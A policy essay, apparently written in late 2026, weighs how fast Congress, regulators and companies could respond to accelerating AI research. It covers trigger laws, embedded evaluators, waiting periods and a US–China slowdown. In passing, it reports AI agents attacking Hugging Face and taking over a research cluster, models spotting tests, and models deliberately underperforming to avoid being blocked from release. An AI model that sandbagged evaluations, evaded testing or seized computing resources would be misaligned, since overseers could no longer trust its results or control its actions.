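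Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic had assumed that danger begins when a company releases a product, but some politicians have since dropped that assumption. Senator Chris Van Hollen, for example, proposed clarifying companies' liability for models they never intend to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

The best evidence of learning in Congress is the change in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in several areas. In November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The stronger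 bill may lose bipartisan support, because Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work of implementing it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes this office only through a single line in its definitions.

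At the start of December, both bills were still waiting for a vote. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte hoped the House would pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress began on 3 January. Lieu wanted his own bill passed by then too. In September, however, the chairman of the House energy and commerce committee had expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027.

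A scandal about chips is a useful comparison. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had linked a former executive at a major Nvidia customer to Chinese intelligence, and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips abroad. A week later it put export restrictions on the customer, Megaspeed, and six other companies. The government took both binding actions within 25 days of the story, though it may already have been preparing the rule. The department already had the legal power to control exports, whereas no federal agency had comparable power over an AI company's internal tests.

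### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races still undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) gives the final Senate result as 56 to 44.

President Trump keeps his veto, so bills will almost certainly need his support to become law, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) explains. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. The table's figures apply if every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

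| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | 0 |
| End debate on most bills in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators does not seem hard, since several have pushed for AI legislation themselves, but finding eleven would be much harder. Trump has called AI safety risks a hoax. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto", although he added that he would probably make deals at some point.

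Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, looks for ways around the veto in *The Congress that could decide AI* (2026). Congress could attach AI measures to bills that a president is reluctant to block, such as the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties already support adding chip restrictions to this year's bill. This route has worked against Trump before, when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him nine days later.

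Wiblin also wants committees to question company staff under oath. He complains that OpenAI still hasn't fully explained an incident in which a swarm of agents took over one of its research clusters. Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature, and they could shorten the recognition stage after the next incident. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, plans to help by assessing the causes of incidents as they happen.

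But it is unclear how much fear of uncontrolled AI influenced the vote. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question did not separate fear of uncontrolled AI from anger about electricity bills, and the new majority could address the bills without doing anything to control AI. The campaign was mostly about the cost of living and corruption, and Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result.

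Congress also has little time. Van Hollen promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days if Senate Democrats chose him as their leader, but they re-elected Chuck Schumer on 1 December. If Congress still met Van Hollen's deadline and passed the FRONTIER Act in mid-April 2027, the Act's main rules would be due in October, almost 15 months after the breach. In the middle accelerating case, a learning window that opened as late as September 2026 would close in December 2027. The regulator would have about two months to enforce the rules and no time to revise them.

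States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Wiblin wants California to take big steps as a stopgap. He evidently does not think the September bills were enough.

### Do warning shots work?

Political scientists have good reasons to expect shocks to matter. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon describes three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A major change becomes possible when the three come together, usually for a short time, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

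In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that focusing events push a subject up the political agenda, but that the result depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them. For example, Congress had argued about oil-spill liability since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. It passed one in August 1990, 17 months after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989.

The events of 2026 support the first half of this theory well. AI safety rose quickly on the agenda, and Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack built more support in Congress than anything except the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. The second half has less support so far, because the FRONTIER Act did not pass quickly even though it was already drafted. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and a proposal, but the political conditions were missing.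 The elections have improved those conditions, so the theory could still turn out to be right. Even then, 17 months would be as long as the longest of the accelerating windows.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected such events to change little. His *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) points out that COVID-19 had killed millions of people, yet governments had not banned experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. Few people profit from those experiments. He argued that if governments could not agree to stop them after a pandemic, they were unlikely to stop AI research, which has far more money behind it.

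The federal record to December fits Soares's prediction, but it is a weak test, because the July attack hurt almost nobody and four months is a short time for Congress to act. COVID-19 is also no longer such a clear example of governments failing to learn. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research. Governments can evidently learn from a warning shot even after Soares has concluded that they won't. But five years is longer than eight of the nine windows for AI in the worked example.

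Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) draws a different argument from a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke poured into a room where people were filling in forms. When people were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful less because it reveals a fire than because it lets everyone react without looking foolish. He expected no event to do this for AI before it was too late.

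Yudkowsky's claim that AI would have no fire alarm now looks partly wrong. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace, and politicians of both parties can discuss the loss of control of AI without embarrassment. According to Wiblin, 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. But an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would have settled whether the danger is real, and the president still denies that it is. His view matters more than most because his veto can raise the number of Senate votes a bill needs from 60 to 67.

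Wiblin concedes that it will probably take another event at least as shocking as the last to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him. He wants people to draft good legislation before that happens. He also expects a severe shock to bring in legislators who know less about AI and voters who want the companies punished. That would make it easier to pass a law but harder to write a good one, as with the PATRIOT Act.

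The activist Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, objects to waiting at all. A fast takeoff strengthens his case, because it may allow only one crisis. In 2026 there were several, and OpenAI apparently reacted faster to the September incident than to the one in July. It could do so because the two systems were similar enough for the same lessons to apply. The incidents were about ten weeks apart, and at the recent pace AI software becomes roughly 1.4 times as good in that time. In the accelerating case, after six doublings, software would become more than eight times as good in ten weeks, and precautions designed after the first incident might be useless against the second.

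## Can institutions be made ready in advance, or AI development slowed?

Members of Congress had already drafted the FRONTIER Act when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it still hadn't become law by December. A government could instead pass rules in advance that take effect when a measured event occurs, which might cut its response from years to weeks. It could also speed up its own procedures, or make AI companies slow down. Waiting periods between new models could add months, perhaps more than a year, to a short learning window. One proposal aims for a decade through a verified deal between the United States and China, but puts the chance of this happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

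### Rules that wait for a trigger

Drafting, bargaining and giving companies time to comply take up most of the three years that an ordinary law takes, and a legislature can do all of this beforehand. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to make preparations and activate them as evidence emerges, because progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

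Activation depends on good information. Chan and colleagues suggest making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures would help outsiders estimate r, which METR did not measure at Anthropic. Current reporting laws either don't properly cover what companies do with AI internally or don't specify the figures to report. Auditors working inside the companies could check the numbers, much as American regulators supervise nuclear plants and banks.

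Chan and colleagues also propose powers that a government could hold in reserve. It could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, pause particular research jobs in a data centre, or make companies run automated research on networks cut off from the internet. They want engineers to build tools for verifying international agreements before any agreement exists, and officials to practise in war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

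A hypothetical law shows how a trigger might work. It requires large AI companies to track how much their software has improved over the previous three months. The trigger is a doubling within that period, compared with the recent norm of one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A company's software has doubled in quality within three months |
| 10 | The company sends its figures to the regulator |
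| 24 | Auditors inside the company finish their check; if they can't settle the matter, the law presumes that the doubling happened |
| 25 | The company must stop using newly trained models to develop their successors |
| 85 | The restriction ends, unless the regulator has extended it |

Responding in 25 days is far better than responding in 36 months, but the trigger level matters as much as the speed. Suppose progress accelerates as in Chan and colleagues' model and a decisive capability is six doublings, or about 15 months, away. The company reaches the trigger after about nine months, and the restriction starts five months before the capability arrives. If the law instead required two doublings within three months, the restriction would start about ten days after the capability arrived.

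A sensitive trigger may go off too early. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic was already two to three times as fast as before, which would mean a doubling every six and a half to ten weeks. At that rate, the hypothetical restriction would already apply. Some people would welcome that, while others would call it a false alarm because AI cannot yet do the most important research by itself.

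Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, and they leave the definition to future work. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help companies pace progress. Perplexity is simple to calculate, but nobody can tell from it when a model will become useful or dangerous, an objection Gwern once made to a similar score.

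Companies could also manipulate the measure. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps a separate one of its own.

AI models may themselves distort test results. In an 80,000 Hours (2026) podcast episode, host Luisa Rodriguez says that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell that researchers were testing it. Researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when they worked out that a high score would prevent their release.

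Reserve powers can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The hypothetical law reduces this danger by applying the same trigger to everyone and ending the restriction after 60 days. The regulator's power to extend the restriction is the part most open to misuse.

Rules written early may also fit badly, as the drafters of the EU AI Act found when ChatGPT appeared. A procedure for quick revision, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would limit that problem. Timing is harder to fix, because Congress would have to pass even a law with a trigger in advance. If that took the usual three years, the law would miss the window in every scenario where AI development accelerates.

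### Faster institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI and politics to two hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Some of the slowness in politics comes from asking a legislature to decide everything. The Commerce Department could act quickly on rented chips because it already had power over exports. Congress could give an AI regulator similar authority to write and revise rules within fixed limits. A permanent regulator would also keep its trained staff and access to companies between crises.

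AI could speed up much of the remaining work by searching company reports for signs of trouble, drafting rules, testing them for loopholes and helping companies comply. Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI safely into policymaking but give little detail. The following table gives guesses, in months, of how much time this might save on a law that would otherwise take three years.

| Stage | Ordinary law | Law with AI help | Regulator with existing authority and AI help |
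|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the danger | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Agree on a rule | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Bring it into force | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Begin to enforce it | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 17 | 6 |

With AI help alone, the law would take effect just as the longest accelerating window closed, and after the other two had closed. Even if AI instantly did everything except the bargaining, the law would take a year. The regulator could act in time in all three cases, but only because the legislature had settled the main political questions when it created the regulator.

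There is little reason to expect AI to make people with opposed interests agree much faster. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic deliberation. That could be useful when people misunderstand each other, but the Americans and Soviets who negotiated the test ban understood their disagreement over inspections well enough and still took almost five years. AI might have helped them design a less intrusive inspection, but it might equally have helped each side find more reasons to refuse.

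In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects that if everyone had assistants that thought 100 times as fast as people, society would change at a pace somewhere between human and machine speed. That speedup might be enough for a regulator, but legislators would still have to persuade each other and their voters.

Using AI in government could also make the original danger worse. Chan and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems. They also worry that automating important state functions would let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. They therefore want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and to consider requiring AI systems to follow the law.

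### Amodei's call to slow down

Slowing AI development would give even unreformed institutions more time. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which suggested to him that in six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

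Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but today's models are good subjects for such research. Adding one year to a 15-month window would still leave an ordinary law nine months late, while adding two would let it arrive three months early.

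Under Amodei's plan, companies would first admit independent evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the last step would be to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that competitors would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before they could negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei compared an international speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, and thought it was barely achievable.

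Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began carrying out its promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. The six are separate from the team that measured Anthropic's acceleration.

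Anthropic gives METR fairly generous terms. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

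OpenAI has also announced that it will admit evaluators in some form. Mowshowitz thinks neither company is giving evaluators an employee's full access, because both have trade secrets to protect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

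Evaluators mainly shorten the time it takes to recognise a danger, which is the first stage of a response. Anthropic may have taken almost four months to acknowledge that it had crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. If evaluators had announced the crossing immediately, governments would have gained those months, more than a quarter of a 15-month window. But evaluators cannot order a company to stop, so the extra time is useful only if somebody else can act on their findings.

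### A waiting period between models

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes them. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Every leading company would have to admit evaluators, observe a waiting period between models, and meet safety thresholds before advancing. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by showing they followed the rules.

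The most original part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new leading model to develop still better ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

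A rough calculation shows what such a rule could achieve at best. It uses the same model of accelerating progress as before, and assumes that each doubling of software quality needs a new AI model and that no progress happens during the wait. The figures are the learning window in months.

| Doublings to a decisive capability | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
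| 6 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 33 |
| 9 | 17 | 21 | 35 | 44 |

A fixed wait slows progress most when progress is fastest. A 60-day wait would lengthen the ninth doubling from about 15 days to about 75. But an ordinary law would arrive in time only if there were nine doublings with a 90-day wait for each. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add at most about four months in total.

The real gains would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait and companies could wait less often by making bigger improvements each time. If each new model were worth two doublings, 90-day waits would add about nine months to the middle window instead of 18. A law would also have to cover improvements that don't require a new model, such as better programs for managing an AI's work, or companies would shift their efforts to those.

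A slowly rising cap on the computing power used to train each model would have a similar weakness. Rodriguez compares it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

She also considers safety checkpoints, which let companies proceed until a model shows a dangerous ability and then make them prove that they can control it. A checkpoint delays a company only until the company solves the problem. But it relies on safety tests that models can often recognise, and it takes effect only after a dangerous model exists. One advantage of a waiting period is that it can begin without anyone first deciding how dangerous a model is.

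Anthropic has taken other steps without waiting for a law. Besides delaying the training of its next model, it has paused general releases of new leading models until it gets better at spotting misuse. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company has moved some staff to safety and security work and plans to move another 100. These actions go beyond what Amodei promised in September, but they are one company's decisions, and it can reverse them.

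Critics disagree about whether Amodei's proposals are too weak or too strong. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control and has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei considers how to align AI but ignores how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also suspects leading companies would help write the rules and then use them to keep competitors out. That suspicion is less convincing because Amodei is willing to let states go further and to keep lawsuits possible.

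### A ten-year slowdown

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, published a much more ambitious proposal in July. *AI 2040* presents its scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI continued to improve at a more ordinary pace. Companies would publish how they train their most advanced models, which would speed up safety research, make cheating easier to detect, and allow other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. Each government would regulate its own companies and be able to verify what the other was doing. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause at systems that outperform top human experts, and they could extend the pause until they could make stronger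 systems safe.

Verification looks feasible on the authors' figures. They estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Companies would need to design and test this equipment before it could be used, so it is one of the clearest cases for preparing in advance.

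Ten years is enough to conclude a typical multilateral treaty and revise it once, but the first agreement would be hard to get in time. Guest guessed that a US–Chinese agreement on AI would take about four years from the start of talks to signature. If talks began in January 2027, the governments would sign in early 2031, by which time superintelligence has already arrived in the scenario without a deal. A crisis might shorten the talks, but Kokotajlo's own median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about two years after that start.

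Perhaps for this reason, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One possible early measure would reserve 80 per cent of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20 per cent for research. Even if governments carried out something like Plan A, he would expect about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, but he supports the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

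### What could go wrong with a slowdown

Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. Rodriguez notes that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month. If a rival had automated all its research, it might gain several months instead, so a company would lose more ground by pausing as the danger grows. OpenAI's safety framework already lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Google released four leading Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

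A law could bind every American company, but not Chinese ones. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese companies continued at full speed and each 90-day wait completely halted American progress, the lead would disappear after two to four models. Kokotajlo is less worried because Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Amodei would protect the lead by controlling advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and by guarding against model theft and distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. These measures might gain some months for a slowdown, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join one. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's first proposal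 an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the United States dominant.

The danger of theft is also a reason to pause before training a dangerous model rather than after, when the company would have to guard the model throughout the pause. This favours Anthropic's decision to delay training while it improves its security. It also fits Christiano's case for pausing work on algorithms now, until companies can prevent theft. He thinks a good effort could gain months or years. That would be enough time to secure the models but perhaps not to pass a new law.

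Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a slowdown postponed those cures by a year, many people who might have lived would die. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which could still transform medicine. That would reduce the harm but not remove it, since a stronger model might find cures that today's cannot. Whether a delay is worth that harm depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. Somebody who shares Christiano's fear of an early AI takeover would accept a year's delay much more readily than somebody who thinks the risk is negligible.

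Others may doubt that slowing down would change the outcome, because if an intelligence explosion is possible, somebody will eventually start one. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it believes people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. A delay would still give institutions time to learn, but companies would keep adding chips in the meantime. Kokotajlo warns that if a deal to slow down collapsed, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began, so the explosion would be faster. A failed slowdown could therefore leave institutions less time to learn than no slowdown at all.

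Plan A's answer is to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. Each government might hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Either arrangement would remove much of the incentive to cheat, but it would require two hostile governments to put some of their most valuable property within each other's reach. That is probably harder than anything the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to under SALT.

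### Who would have to agree

Many useful preparations need no new law, and some of the strongest measures could start with one country.

| Measure | Who could begin without a new law or treaty | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans, war games and AI tools for officials | Governments, under existing powers | Mostly unnecessary |
| Development of verification equipment | Companies and governments that pay for it | An agreement to use it |
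| Evaluators inside companies | Companies that consent, as Anthropic has | A statute |
| Reports on AI R&D automation | Companies, voluntarily | A federal or state statute |
| A wait between models | One company at a time | A statute |
| A restriction that a trigger switches on | Nobody | A statute |
| A joint slowdown by American companies | Nobody safely, without an antitrust exemption | A statute |
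| Incident sharing with China | The two governments, which have opened a channel | A treaty, though it can work without one |
| Plan A | Each government could start at home | National laws and an international agreement |

The US administration supports some of the voluntary measures but opposes a slowdown. It has encouraged companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat notes, and the White House accord recommended steps similar to Amodei's evaluators. Romero reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's first call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump could veto any federal statute in the table. States could require reports and evaluators sooner, unless Congress overrode their laws.

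An agreement with China might need less from Congress than a domestic waiting period would. A president could make it a political commitment, like the Iran nuclear deal, and avoid a Senate vote. Congress would still have to pass a law if the president lacked the power to make American companies comply. The next president could withdraw, and by then the world might have many more chips than when the slowdown began.
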